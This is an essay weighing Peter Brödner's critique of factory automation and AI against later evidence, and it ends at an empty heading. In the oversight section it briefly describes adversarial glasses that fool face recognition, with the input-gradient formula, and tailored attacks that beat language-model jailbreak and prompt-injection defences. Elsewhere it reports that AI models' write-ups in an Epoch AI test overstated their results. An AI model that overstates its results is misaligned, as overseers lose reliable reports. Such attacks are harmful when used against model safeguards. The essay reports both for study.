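# Peter Brödner's critique of automation and the present debate about AI and work

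## What did Brödner argue about factory automation, and what happened?

Peter Brödner is a German production engineer and researcher on work. Since the 1980s he has argued that factories run by computers without skilled workers will fail, and that engineers should instead build computers as tools for skilled people. He made the same arguments against neural networks in the 1990s and against ChatGPT in 2023. His claims about factories have the most evidence to judge them by, because industry has had some forty years to test them.

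Brödner was himself an automation researcher. He studied mechanical engineering in Karlsruhe and Berlin and took his doctorate in 1974 at an institute for production automation in Berlin, according to his University of Siegen staff page, *Prof. Dr. Peter Brödner*. From 1976 to 1989 he managed publicly funded development projects in industry on machine-tool programming, flexible manufacturing systems and production planning. He worked first for a federal programme on the "humanisation of working life", founded on the idea that better working conditions would raise productivity, and then at the research centre in Karlsruhe. From 1989 until he retired in 2005, he was research director for production systems at the Institut Arbeit und Technik (Institute for Work and Technology) in Gelsenkirchen.

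Brödner's most influential book, *Fabrik 2000*, came out in 1985, and the English version, *The Shape of Future Technology*, followed in 1990. The sociologist Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen remembers *Fabrik 2000* as a bestseller that addressed the core of the German debate about factory work. He said this in a speech honoring Brödner when Siegen made him an honorary professor, so his estimate may be generous. But Hirsch-Kreinsen knew the field at first hand, and he also raised two serious objections in the speech (Hirsch-Kreinsen 2014, *Laudatio für Peter Brödner anlässlich der Verleihung der Honorarprofessur*).

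Brödner was a precursor of today's debate about AI and work in the sense that he raised its questions early, though he was not the first to do so. West Germans had argued intensely about machines replacing people in the 1950s and 1960s, in a debate that Hessler (2015), in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, traces to the United States. Raising the questions early also does not prove that he influenced the present debate. Brödner (2023) recalls that his 1997 book criticising neural networks, *Der überlistete Odysseus* ("Odysseus Outwitted"), found little response at the time.

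### Two paths for the factory

Brödner wanted to replace the kind of factory that the American engineer Frederick Taylor had described in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylorism takes planning away from workers. Specialists study a job, work out the "one best way" to do it and give the worker detailed instructions. Pruijt, a researcher at Erasmus University, explains that managers who break a craft into many small tasks gain control over the process and can hire lower-paid workers to do them.

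Computers entered this kind of factory piecemeal. By the 1970s firms had separate programs for design, planning, machining and cost accounting. Many of these needed the same data, which staff retyped for each program, making mistakes. Linking the programs through one database was an obvious remedy, and it became the core of computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), the 1980s programme to run factories largely by computer. Brödner (2018) recounts in *Die dritte Welle der »automatischen Fabrik«* that the promoters of CIM also set their hopes on expert systems. These programs apply rules written down from what human experts say they know, and a slogan of the day was "Experts go, expert systems stay."

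In 1984, Günter Spur, a leading German production scientist, made the most confident prediction of the automated factory. He foresaw a factory that would make a varied range of goods automatically, like an organism with its intelligence stored in programs. "At this higher stage of development the factory will need machine intelligence," he wrote.

*Fabrik 2000* answered that this was one possible future among others. Its main thesis was that the factory of the time could develop along two paths. Brödner called one technocentric, meaning design that aims to replace human skill with machinery. He called the other anthropocentric, or human-centred, meaning that skilled people stay in charge of the work and use computers as tools. In *Industrie 4.0 und Big Data*, a lecture given decades later, Brödner (2014) presented the two as rival answers to long lead times, high stocks and weak productivity.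 On the technocentric path, "intelligent" computers were to provide the flexibility and expert systems were to take over from people. On the human-centred path, the firm would recombine related tasks and give them to a group.

In practice that meant organizing work in production cells. In a conventional workshop, all the lathes stand in one department and all the milling machines in another, and parts wait in a queue at each. A cell groups the machines needed for a family of similar parts, and a small team makes those parts from start to finish. Waiting times shrink and scheduling gets simpler, because the team members decide among themselves what a central office previously had to calculate.

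Brödner disputed what computers in factories should be used for, but he did not object to networks or shared data. At a trade fair in 1988, his Karlsruhe programme exhibited an integrated production line whose machines exchanged data over Ethernet, with software designed around skilled workers.

Brödner argued that the technocentric path would fail because explicit knowledge cannot replace tacit knowledge, a distinction he took from the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Gilbert Ryle. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Explicit knowledge is stated in words, rules, formulas or data. In Brödner's account, the know-how comes first, and people make some aspects of it explicit by observing a practice, forming concepts about it and analysing it. Applying that explicit knowledge to a particular case again takes know-how, so a factory that kept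 the rules but dismissed its workers would lose the know-how it needed to apply the rules.

He also made an argument about markets, most clearly in his chapter of *Aspects of Integrated Company Renewal* (1997). He granted that Taylorism had been very successful as long as firms sold simple products in large numbers to stable markets. Once customers wanted variety and products changed quickly, firms that kept the system had to add specialists, and then more coordination between them, which slowed the firms down when they needed to be quicker. CIM tried to automate that structure, whereas Brödner thought it should be abolished. Some of this is hindsight, since CIM was already in trouble by 1997, but the division into two paths dates from 1985, before the trouble began.

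### One lathe, programmed twice

A lathe, for example, spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On a numerically controlled lathe, a program contains the dimensions from the drawing, coded as numbers, and the control unit converts them into movements of the tool. Suppose a workshop has an order for twenty thin steel shafts.

In the usual arrangement of the 1970s, a programmer in the planning office reads the drawing, picks the tools, looks up cutting speeds in tables and writes the program. The operator loads it, clamps the steel and presses start. Suppose this batch of steel is slightly harder than the tables assume, or the shaft is so thin that it begins to vibrate. The operator hears the cut change and sees the rough surface, and may know that a slower speed or a different order of cuts would help. But the office controls the program, so the operator can only stop the machine and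 report the fault. The lathe then stands idle until the office sends a corrected program. The programmer, who was not there, has to guess the cause from the operator's description.

To program the same order at the machine, the operator enters the shape of the shaft on a screen. The control unit calculates the path of the tool and displays it as a picture, and the operator chooses speeds and cutting depths. When the first shaft vibrates, the operator changes the program on the spot, tries again and saves the version that works, so the other nineteen shafts come out right.

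In both cases the computer does the geometry, which is explicit knowledge, and does it better than a person would. The cases differ in whether the person who can hear a fault in the cut may also correct it. Judging that a cut sounds wrong, and that a little less speed should fix it, relies largely on tacit knowledge.

Neither arrangement was a technical necessity. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2004), in *Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik*, compared how numerical control developed in the United States and West Germany, drawing on more than thirty interviews with the engineers who had built it. The technology began in the late 1940s with John T. Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who wanted a better way to make templates for helicopter rotor blades, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed a working prototype in 1952. American development then served the military aircraft industry,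 which needed very complicated parts, and until the 1970s operators generally could not program American controls at the machine. German makers more often built simpler controls that let the operator step in. There were good reasons to program an aircraft part with a difficult curved surface in an office, but few to program twenty shafts there.

Brödner's most successful project was *Werkstattorientierte Programmierverfahren* (WOP, "workshop-oriented programming methods"), which he oversaw in the second half of the 1980s. It was a joint project with the German machine tool industry to develop controls that skilled workers could program at the machine. Hirsch-Kreinsen calls it a milestone and says its results influenced machine tool controls for years. Later developments fit that judgement. *Werkstattorientierte Produktionsunterstützung am WOP-Zentrum Berlin* (1992) describes a WOP centre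 in Berlin that passed the approach on to users and vendors. According to the machinery dealer Höchsmann, the woodworking machinery manufacturer HOMAG began developing a system named woodWOP in the early 1990s, which brought programming back from the office to the machine and later spread to planning offices too. Siemens' *RBZ Steinburg*, a report on a training centre in northern Germany, describes instructors learning to program lathes and milling machines on the shop floor with the company's current controls.

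It is harder to say how much of this goes back to Brödner's project. In the early 1960s, two decades before WOP, German engineers who toured American factories were already contrasting highly automated machines with simple ones that a skilled worker could program. The microprocessor, which allowed a control unit to store and edit programs at the machine, would have encouraged shop-floor programming even without public funding. WOP probably strengthened an existing German habit and gave it good software. That is still more than most research programmes achieve, and it is the clearest case of Brödner's ideas being built into equipment that people use.

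### How computer-integrated manufacturing ended

Firms that adopted CIM kept their computers but missed the goals for which they had bought them. The best figures come from Switzerland, where Strohm and Kuark, two work psychologists in Zurich, reported on a survey of 917 companies in machine building, electronics, metalworking and the processing industries. The companies widely used computer-aided functions. They had wanted more flexibility and better economic results, but most had achieved neither at the time of the survey. The difficulties they named most often were technical shortcomings, a lack of qualifications, the organisation of work and poor acceptance among employees.

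The researchers then studied sixty of the companies closely. They found a rather centralised structure in 63 per cent of them, and judged that 86 per cent of production workers' tasks did not add up to complete and challenging jobs. In projects to introduce production planning and control systems, the companies had spent on average 71 per cent of the budget on hardware and software and only 4 per cent on training.

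Like Brödner, Strohm and Kuark concluded that this one-sided attention to technology was the main reason for the disappointment. The evidence points that way but doesn't settle the matter. The technical complaints included software bugs, unreliable systems and trouble connecting networks, and a believer in CIM could reply that better engineering would fix all of these without any change to the organisation. Also, only two of the sixty companies counted as fully "work-oriented", the researchers' term for something close to human-centred production, and two are too few for a reliable comparison. Both halved their cycle times. One also raised on-time delivery from between 70 and 80 per cent to nearly 100, and by its managers' own estimate about 70 per cent of the improvement came from reorganisation and training, although the technology had cost far more. The other doubled its turnover per employee.

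Brödner's explanation is strongest for the expert systems, which had a problem of their own. To build one, an engineer interviews an expert and writes down the rules. The lathe operator might say to reduce the speed if the cut chatters. The engineer then has to specify what counts as chatter, how much to reduce the speed, and when the cause is actually a worn tool or a badly clamped workpiece. Each answer is another rule with its own gaps. The operator doesn't work from such a list and so cannot recite it. Brödner notes the irony that the attempt to extract experts' knowledge for CIM revealed how much of it they could not state.

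The argument applies to rules that people write down. It does not rule out a machine acquiring such skill in another way, such as from examples. Brödner later forecast that newer AI would fail as CIM had, but this forecast depends on showing that machines can't acquire the skill in any other way.

### How far human-centred production spread

Attention moved from CIM to Japan. In 1990 *The Machine That Changed the World*, a study of the car industry, reported that the leading producers assembled cars twice as productively as conventional ones, and "lean production" became the new model. According to Brödner and Oehlke (2008), in *Introduction: Shaping Work and Technology*, disappointment with computers helped lean production spread, since economists at the time were puzzling over why heavy spending on computers did so little for productivity.

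Brödner saw this as vindication. He argued that the best firms, which in mechanical engineering were about three times as productive as the average, owed their lead more to teams of skilled people than to advanced computing. Japan's lean production was evidence against the factory without people, but much weaker evidence for a factory in which workers plan their own work. More than 90 per cent of employees in Japan's large manufacturing companies worked in groups, though Brödner's own 1997 chapter says that until shortly before then, group work had mostly meant rotating between jobs in an otherwise conventional workplace.

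Most European firms did not take Brödner's path. In 1997 he said that a small minority of pioneers had changed, while the rest had adopted new rhetoric but kept more or less the same practice. In the Swiss case studies, firms were readier to let workers program machines than plan production. The manufacturing department had completely taken over the programming of its machines in 45 per cent of the companies, but had taken over the drawing up of operation plans in only 12 per cent. A survey of more than 6,000 firms in the European Union, which Brödner and Oehlke cite, found little progress towards participatory and flexible forms of work outside Northern Europe.

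Public support faded too. The European Commission backed the idea for a while with a project on "anthropocentric production systems". Brödner's institute commissioned a study for the project, *Technological preconditions for skilled production work in computer integrated manufacturing*, from Hirsch-Kreinsen, Köhler and colleagues (1990). But the large European technology programmes included very few human-centred projects, and during the 1990s France and the Netherlands abandoned several national schemes while Germany cut its funding.

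Brödner (2007), in *From Taylorism to competence-based production*, looked back on four decades of factory automation. He described the rise and fall of computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), followed by a period of confusion and experiment. Production built on workers' competence had emerged from that period "in sharp contrast to the majority of less sustainable forms of organisational renewal". In 1997 he had written that the Taylor model was bound to fail under the new market conditions and that only firms able to learn could survive. Ten years later most firms had survived by other means, often by cutting costs and outsourcing, which Brödner calls the "low road". He was right that the factory without people would disappoint, but that did not mean his alternative would prevail, and on the whole it has not.

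Brödner attributed the slow uptake to three obstacles. Existing computer systems had the old division of labour built into them, people's income and status depended on their current positions, and the unspoken assumptions of a workplace are hard to change because nobody notices them. These reasons are plausible, but they could be used to defend his theory however slow the uptake was. A simpler possible explanation is that the change was not profitable for many firms.

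The most recent evidence partly supports that simpler explanation. Germany launched "Industry 4.0", a programme to modernise manufacturing with networked digital technology, in 2011, and in 2021 the European Commission announced "Industry 5.0", which includes human-centred work among its official goals. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, finds that companies have so far participated very little in Industry 5.0, and expects human-centred work to lose political weight as governments turn to economic crisis and AI. He reports that the economic benefits of such work arrive only in the long term, while the costs and risks come early. Some of the resistance comes from workers themselves. Low-skilled workers, for example in logistics, often prefer predictable routines because they find them less stressful, and employees have at various times rejected experiments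 with group work. Brödner's picture of a worker who wants to plan, program and improve fits trained machinists better than it fits workers in general. Hirsch-Kreinsen traces both programmes to the socio-technical approach of the Tavistock Institute in London, whose researchers were studying work groups in British coal mines around 1950, long before *Fabrik 2000*.

In 2014, Hirsch-Kreinsen raised two objections to Brödner's method. Brödner recommends that firms introduce technology in short cycles, with the people affected taking part and revising the design in each cycle. Hirsch-Kreinsen doubted that most companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, have the understanding, staff and methods to do this. He also suspected that Brödner was inconsistent. Brödner attacks engineers for believing that they can model and control a workplace, but his own comprehensive scheme of participatory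 design seems to assume that somebody can plan and steer a firm.

Brödner has a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, which he had published long before. In the 1997 chapter he separates what managers can design, such as tasks, equipment and training, from the shared habits and assumptions of a workforce, which change only as people learn together. Managers can start and encourage that learning but cannot control it, and it may break down at any time. Someone who expected plans to go wrong would choose short cycles of revision.

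The doubt about capacity is harder to answer, and Brödner's own list of requirements strengthens it. Employees need regular information about the firm's markets and finances, every group needs agreed objectives, and everyone involved needs a fair amount of trust and some skill in settling conflicts. A workshop with thirty employees and a full order book may not have the capacity for any of this. Any solution probably has to come from outside the firm. Between 1990 and 1995, a Swedish public fund spent more than three billion euros on about 25,000 workplace projects, and Northern Europe was the only region where the survey of 6,000 firms found more than small progress. This is a correlation, and Nordic workplaces differ from German ones in many other ways, but it suggests that human-centred production spread best where firms did not have to bear the cost alone.

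## Can AI do work that depends on tacit knowledge?

Brödner blamed the failure of the automated factory on tacit knowledge, the part of skilled work that nobody can put into words. From the 1990s he argued that the same obstacle would stop neural networks, and he extended the argument to ChatGPT in March 2023, in what appears to be his latest text on AI. If he is right, AI will reach a limit in any job that requires skilled judgement, however much computing power it gets. Most of his premises are sound, but one step in the argument fails.

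### From skill to the limits of computers

In *»Künstliche Intelligenz«*, Brödner (2023) reprints a 2018 paper that adds detail to his claim that skill comes before theory. According to the paper, people stop to describe what they are doing only when a routine fails. Their description is always partial, because every concept captures only some features of a situation.

A programmer can work only from a description of a skilled practice. In a 2022 article for the German computing magazine FIfF-Kommunikation, Brödner breaks programming into stages. Developers and users first describe a practice in words. The developers then remove whatever depends on the situation until only standard symbols and operations remain, and turn these into a procedure that a machine can run. For a lathe operator, "the cut sounds wrong" might become "vibration above a certain level", and then a comparison of two numbers.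 The computer can make that comparison, but it has no access to anything else the operator heard. Brödner concludes that computers can support skilled judgement but cannot replace it.

Brödner thinks this judgement matters most when nobody has a method yet. His example is Thales, who worked out the height of a pyramid by comparing its shadow with that of an upright stick. If a one-metre stick casts a two-metre shadow, a pyramid with a 280-metre shadow is 140 metres high. A computer can do the division, but somebody first had to see that the ratio of height to shadow is the same for the stick and the pyramid. Brödner follows the American philosopher Charles Peirce in calling this abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, and he holds that computers cannot do it.

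### Three waves

Brödner also argues from history. In a 2017 paper he counted three waves of exuberance about computers in manufacturing, roughly thirty years apart. In the first, in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described an automatic factory with a computer at its centre and instruments as its sense organs. The second, in the 1980s, centred on computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) and expert systems, and the third, in the 2010s, on the "smart factory" of networked machines that adapt to one another. The first two failed because of practical difficulties, and each time, he says, people rediscovered the value of human skill. By 2022 he saw signs that the third would fail too, and in 2023 he treated ChatGPT as the latest case of euphoria that soon gives way to disappointment.

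Brödner had some good examples, such as IBM's Watson. It won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but several cancer centres gave up on it and IBM sold its health division in 2022.

Still, two completed waves are too few to establish a pattern, and Brödner makes the pattern less clear by describing several smaller waves after the 1950s. His theory also doesn't account for differences in technique. Expert systems failed because engineers had to write down the rules, which is no reason to expect the same failure from a program that doesn't need written rules. Brödner complains that promoters of AI never consider that their whole approach might be wrong, but his own theory doesn't allow for an approach that works. A financial crash could end the present boom and prove him right about the investors, but the programs would keep the abilities they already have.

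### What a network learns from examples

Brödner saw early that neural networks differ from expert systems. In *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens* ("The Gospel of the Robo Sapiens", 2001), he granted that neural networks achieved astonishing things where similarities are hard to define formally. In *Grenzen und Widersprüche der Entwicklung und Anwendung ›Autonomer Systeme‹* (2019), he wrote that they can learn patterns that explicit descriptions capture badly or not at all, such as handwritten letters. He added that the results are uncertain and that training usually takes roughly a million examples.

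The same paper gives the mathematics. A network calculates its output from an input by means of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Training changes each weight W by the rule

W(new) = W(old) − η × ∂L/∂W

Here ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

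Suppose a network with a single weight calculates how much to slow a lathe by multiplying the vibration reading by the weight. With a reading of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the result is 1 per cent, but the operator slowed the lathe by 3 per cent. If the loss is the squared error, its rate of change with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and the next result for the same reading is 2.6 per cent. Real networks adjust millions or billions of weights this way, using many examples.

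No one defines a bad vibration or asks the operator for a rule. Brödner is right that computers execute only formal procedures, but his argument fails here because the developers of a learned system formalise the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the network learns the skill from examples of people using it. Brödner's own paper contains a counterexample, which he treats as a special case.

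Brödner's argument conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that people cannot fully write down their skill, that machines therefore cannot reproduce it, and that machines do not understand what they are doing. The failure of expert systems supports the first claim. So does the rise of learned systems, since, as he points out, interest in neural networks revived partly because hand-written rules had reached their limits. But machines may still be able to reproduce a skill that people cannot fully write down.

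Customer support offers good evidence from an ordinary job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who did not. The assistant was a language model trained further on past support chats, including information about which agents were top performers. It suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could ignore them.

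Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was down, so they had apparently learned from it. We would expect these results if the model had captured some of the best agents' know-how and made it available to the others.

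The study does not show that a machine can do the whole job, since a person read every suggestion and decided what to send. Support work also suits this method unusually well because it happens in writing and the company records whether the problem was solved. A machinist leaves far fewer traces of what they noticed and why they acted. Brödner therefore still identifies a real difficulty, but it is a shortage of suitable examples, which a firm can reduce with sensors and recordings.

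### One method for many tasks

In 2019 Brödner claimed that methods for learned systems carry over to other tasks only to a very limited extent. Developers usually had to work out a separate method for each task, often with more effort than the result was worth. He therefore rejected the 2017 claim by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors that AI was a general-purpose technology like electricity.

This was a reasonable description of many systems at the time, but a poor forecast. A network that recognised letters then could not play Go. Developers now train one large model on a vast body of text and use it for translation, programming, customer support and mathematics. In 2001 Brödner also listed the interpreting telephone among the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's unproven assertions. It was unproven then, but Samsung has sold phones that interpret calls since January 2024.

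### Words without meaning

Brödner's objection to GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, is that it calculates relations between words without their meaning. To explain this, Brödner uses a much simpler program that predicts one word from another. The program stores two lists of numbers for every word, one for when the word is given and one for when it is a candidate for prediction. To score a candidate, it multiplies the given word's list by the candidate's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then turns each score u into a probability:

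p(candidate) = exp(u of the candidate) / sum of exp(u) over all words

With only two candidates, scored 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 88 and 12 per cent. Training adjusts the lists so that words which occur together in real texts get higher scores. GPT is far more complicated and takes account of long passages, but Brödner thinks the principle is the same. The numbers reflect how people use words and have no connection to the things the words stand for. The text may therefore be right or wrong, and a reader cannot tell which at a glance.

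Language models make things up, and readers often fail to notice. A lack of meaning is not enough to explain this, because a pocket calculator attaches no meaning to numbers either and is almost perfectly reliable. The only way to find out how reliable a program is at a particular job is to test it on that job.

Whether language models understand anything is a separate dispute, and Brödner partly settles it by definition. He holds that meaning arises only when living beings with bodies act together in a social world, so no computer could understand anything, whatever it did. He may be right. But if a program could do every task in an office and still not count as understanding, then its lack of understanding does not show which tasks it can do.

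### Gödel's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Brödner's most ambitious argument is that if even mathematics, the most formal subject, cannot be completely mechanised, then other kinds of thinking cannot be either. He relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them.

Gödel gave every formula a number. In the simplified version Brödner presents, x is 8 and the equals sign is 5, so x = x becomes 858. Statements about formulas and proofs then become statements about numbers, which a system that includes arithmetic can express. Gödel used this to construct a formula, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system has no contradictions, it cannot prove G, so G is true. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof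 in the system.

So mathematics does resist complete mechanisation. But Brödner also takes Gödel's proof as a sign of a human creativity that formal procedures cannot reach, because Gödel could look at the system from outside and see that G was true. The theorem does not support this. It concerns formulas that have no proof in a given system, and it does not prevent a computer from finding proofs that do exist. A computer could in principle find them all by checking every possible string of symbols, shortest first. That would take absurdly long, but a better search method reduces the time.

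Machines can also take the outside view. To conclude that G is true, Gödel had to assume that the system contains no contradiction. If somebody adds that assumption as an axiom, a computer can prove G in the enlarged system. The enlarged system has its own unprovable formula, but mathematicians have no advantage over the computer there, since they have no general method for telling which systems are free of contradictions. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of Gödel's theorem.

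In 2001 Brödner mocked the forecasts that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had made in the late 1950s. One was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Simon was wrong about the date, but in 1996, five years before Brödner's review, a program by the computer scientist William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of a far more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*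 (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

Alpöge supplied some of the judgement, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof therefore does not show that the model could have managed alone. But mathematicians had failed to solve the problem since 1859, and Claude seems to have taken part in the creative step that Brödner reserved for people.

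Brödner could reply that mathematics is a special case. He made this argument in 2019 about the board game Go, after the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players. He wrote that the rules of a game define it completely, so an algorithm that plays better than people had to exist, and that we can learn little about human abilities in general from its success. Proofs also have an exact standard of success. This is a good reason not to infer too much from the new proof, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that mathematical creativity lies beyond the reach of formal procedures.

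### Inventing a method

Most work has no proof checker, and results on such work favour Brödner more. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

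In FIfF-Kommunikation, Brödner distinguishes tasks, which have a known method, from problems, for which somebody still has to find one. Inventing a training method is a problem, and the models did badly at it. But under his theory machines cannot do this kind of work at all, and the better model got 15 per cent of the way. Epoch AI's test covers only one invention and a few models, and the Riemann hypothesis was also a problem without a known method. A more likely explanation is that models do worst where feedback is slow, expensive or ambiguous. In mathematics a checker can reject a bad step at once, whereas a training experiment may be expensive and still not show why an idea failed.

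### Skill in the hands

Manual skill is closest to what Brödner originally had in mind. In the 2018 paper, he argued that giving a computer a robot body changes nothing fundamental, because sensors and motors produce only automatic movement, not the experience of a living body.

Robots can nevertheless learn some manual skills from people who never describe them. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements (*A VLA That Learns From Experience*, 2025). People first steered the robot's arms by remote control to show it a task. The robot then practised, and a person took over to correct it when it went wrong. The model learned from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from practice and corrections more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its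 failures. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

This undermines the idea that manual know-how must be put into words before a machine can use it. It is weaker evidence about skilled trades, because folding the same kind of box repeatedly takes a delicate touch but little of the judgement a machinist needs when a thin shaft starts to vibrate. The research dates from November 2025, and robots may well do more by now. On present evidence, Brödner's claim looks too strong for repetitive handling, but the question is still open for the work of an experienced machinist.

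### Whose intelligence is it?

Brödner's best reply is that none of these achievements belongs to the machine. He says a program contains the intelligence of its designers, and compares AI to a conjuring trick in which the magician must put the rabbit into the hat before pulling it out. One can extend this argument to the people whose work supplied the data. The support assistant was good because it learned from chats written by good agents, and the robots could fold boxes because people had shown them how.

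This is largely true, and it matters for credit and perhaps for pay. A support agent whose best replies now help thousands of colleagues has contributed something that an hourly wage does not cover. It also affects how well the systems will work in future. Brödner notes that a trained network works only as long as the context stays the same. When a company launches a new product, somebody has to work out how to deal with its faults before the system has good chats to learn from. A firm that has let its best agents go may have nobody to do that.

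But the reply does not show that machines cannot replace skilled work. Brödner remarks that nobody would call a washing machine intelligent, although it has a sophisticated control system. All the intelligence in it came from engineers, yet it took over most of the work of washing by hand. The comparison with the rabbit also fits some cases better than others. The developers of the support assistant put the best agents' chats into it, and it produced similar chats. Anthropic's developers gave Claude a great deal of mathematics that other people had written, but they could not have put in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one.

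## Can people oversee automated systems they do not understand?

Even a system that does skilled work well makes mistakes that somebody has to catch, and Brödner doubts that people can. He argues that learned systems such as neural networks fail in ways nobody can foresee or explain, and that people who work alongside automation lose the practice and attention they need when it fails. He therefore advised firms to keep learned systems out of skilled work for the time being. Good evidence supports both worries, but the advice was too sweeping.

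### Small changes, gross errors

In his 2019 paper on the limits of "autonomous" systems, Brödner describes an experiment from 2016 in which Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with patterned glasses. The software took a man wearing one pair for the actress Milla Jovovich. The method resembles training in reverse. An attacker who knows the network leaves its weights alone and adjusts the picture instead:

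x(new) = x(old) − η × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the colour of one dot on the frames, η is again the step size, and L now measures how far the output is from the name the attacker wants. After many steps, a person still sees a man in garish glasses, but the network processes the pattern as details of another face.

Ten years later, deliberate attacks still work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, others to stop instructions hidden in a text from taking over the model. Attacks tailored to each defence beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

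Systems can also go wrong when nobody attacks them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from the British health service. The software found 54 per cent of the cancers, compared with 44 per cent for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold, the score above which the software flags a scan. Brittleness is still a problem, but in this case a trial run revealed it before it could harm a patient.

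### Answers that nobody can explain

Brödner's complaint about opacity is that even the developers cannot follow why a network gave a particular result, so its users can only trust it blindly. In a 2020 paper, reprinted in his 2023 collection, Brödner adds that some systems are unpredictable because their behaviour depends on their history. An ordinary calculation gives the same output y whenever it gets the same input x. A system with an internal state z, in a model he takes from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, works differently:

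y = f(x, z) and z(new) = g(x, z)

Suppose a scheduling program gives each new order the next free day on the lathe. A planner who enters the same order twice gets Tuesday the first time and Wednesday the second, because the first request changed the program's internal state, z. The planner soon works out the rule for a single program. But when dozens of programs react to one another, z includes the state of all of them, and an observer can no longer infer the rule from outside, even if each program is simple.

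Brödner made this claim about groups of interacting programs, not about a single network, whose weights normally stay fixed after training. But an ordinary chatbot now has a similar effect on its users. It can answer the same question differently because its input includes the earlier conversation and it usually picks words partly at random. This breaks a basic rule of ergonomics, that a tool should behave as its user expects.

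His remedy was a system that could explain its results on demand. Until one existed, he wanted firms to use learned systems only for tasks they could automate completely and reliably. Chatbots will now explain any answer, but this hardly meets his condition, since the explanation may have little to do with how the chatbot computed the answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that software usually computes such explanations after the result. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result, and a persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell correct results from wrong ones.

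Explanation may also matter less than Brödner thought. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they knew from experience what it did. A good record can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain, as long as somebody keeps the record and new cases are similar to the past ones.

### Taking back the wheel

Brödner's second worry comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Engineers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The machine tends to fail in unusual situations, which demand the most skill. But operators who seldom do the job by hand get out of practice, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. More reliable automation makes this worse, since operators practise even less.

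Brödner applies this to a car that drives itself until it needs help. He says a driver takes 7 to 10 seconds to grasp the situation and regain control. At 150 kilometres per hour, the car travels between 290 and 420 metres in that time. If its sensors detect an obstacle 200 metres ahead, it reaches the obstacle in less than five seconds.

No alarm can solve this problem, but a car that never needs a passenger to take over avoids it. The robotaxis of the American company Waymo have no driver. When one cannot continue, it has to stop safely by itself. Remote staff can give it guidance, but nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. The cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the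 same cities. That difference is large, although the company produced the figures itself and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain. Most of the driving was also in cities, far below 150 kilometres per hour.

Driverless cars fit Brödner's advice to use learned systems only where they can do the whole task. The problem he describes arises when a task is divided so that a person must take over from a failing machine at short notice. Pilots still need to be able to do this, because an aircraft in flight cannot pull over as a car usually can.

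Some skills fade more than others. Brödner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

### Do people lose their skill?

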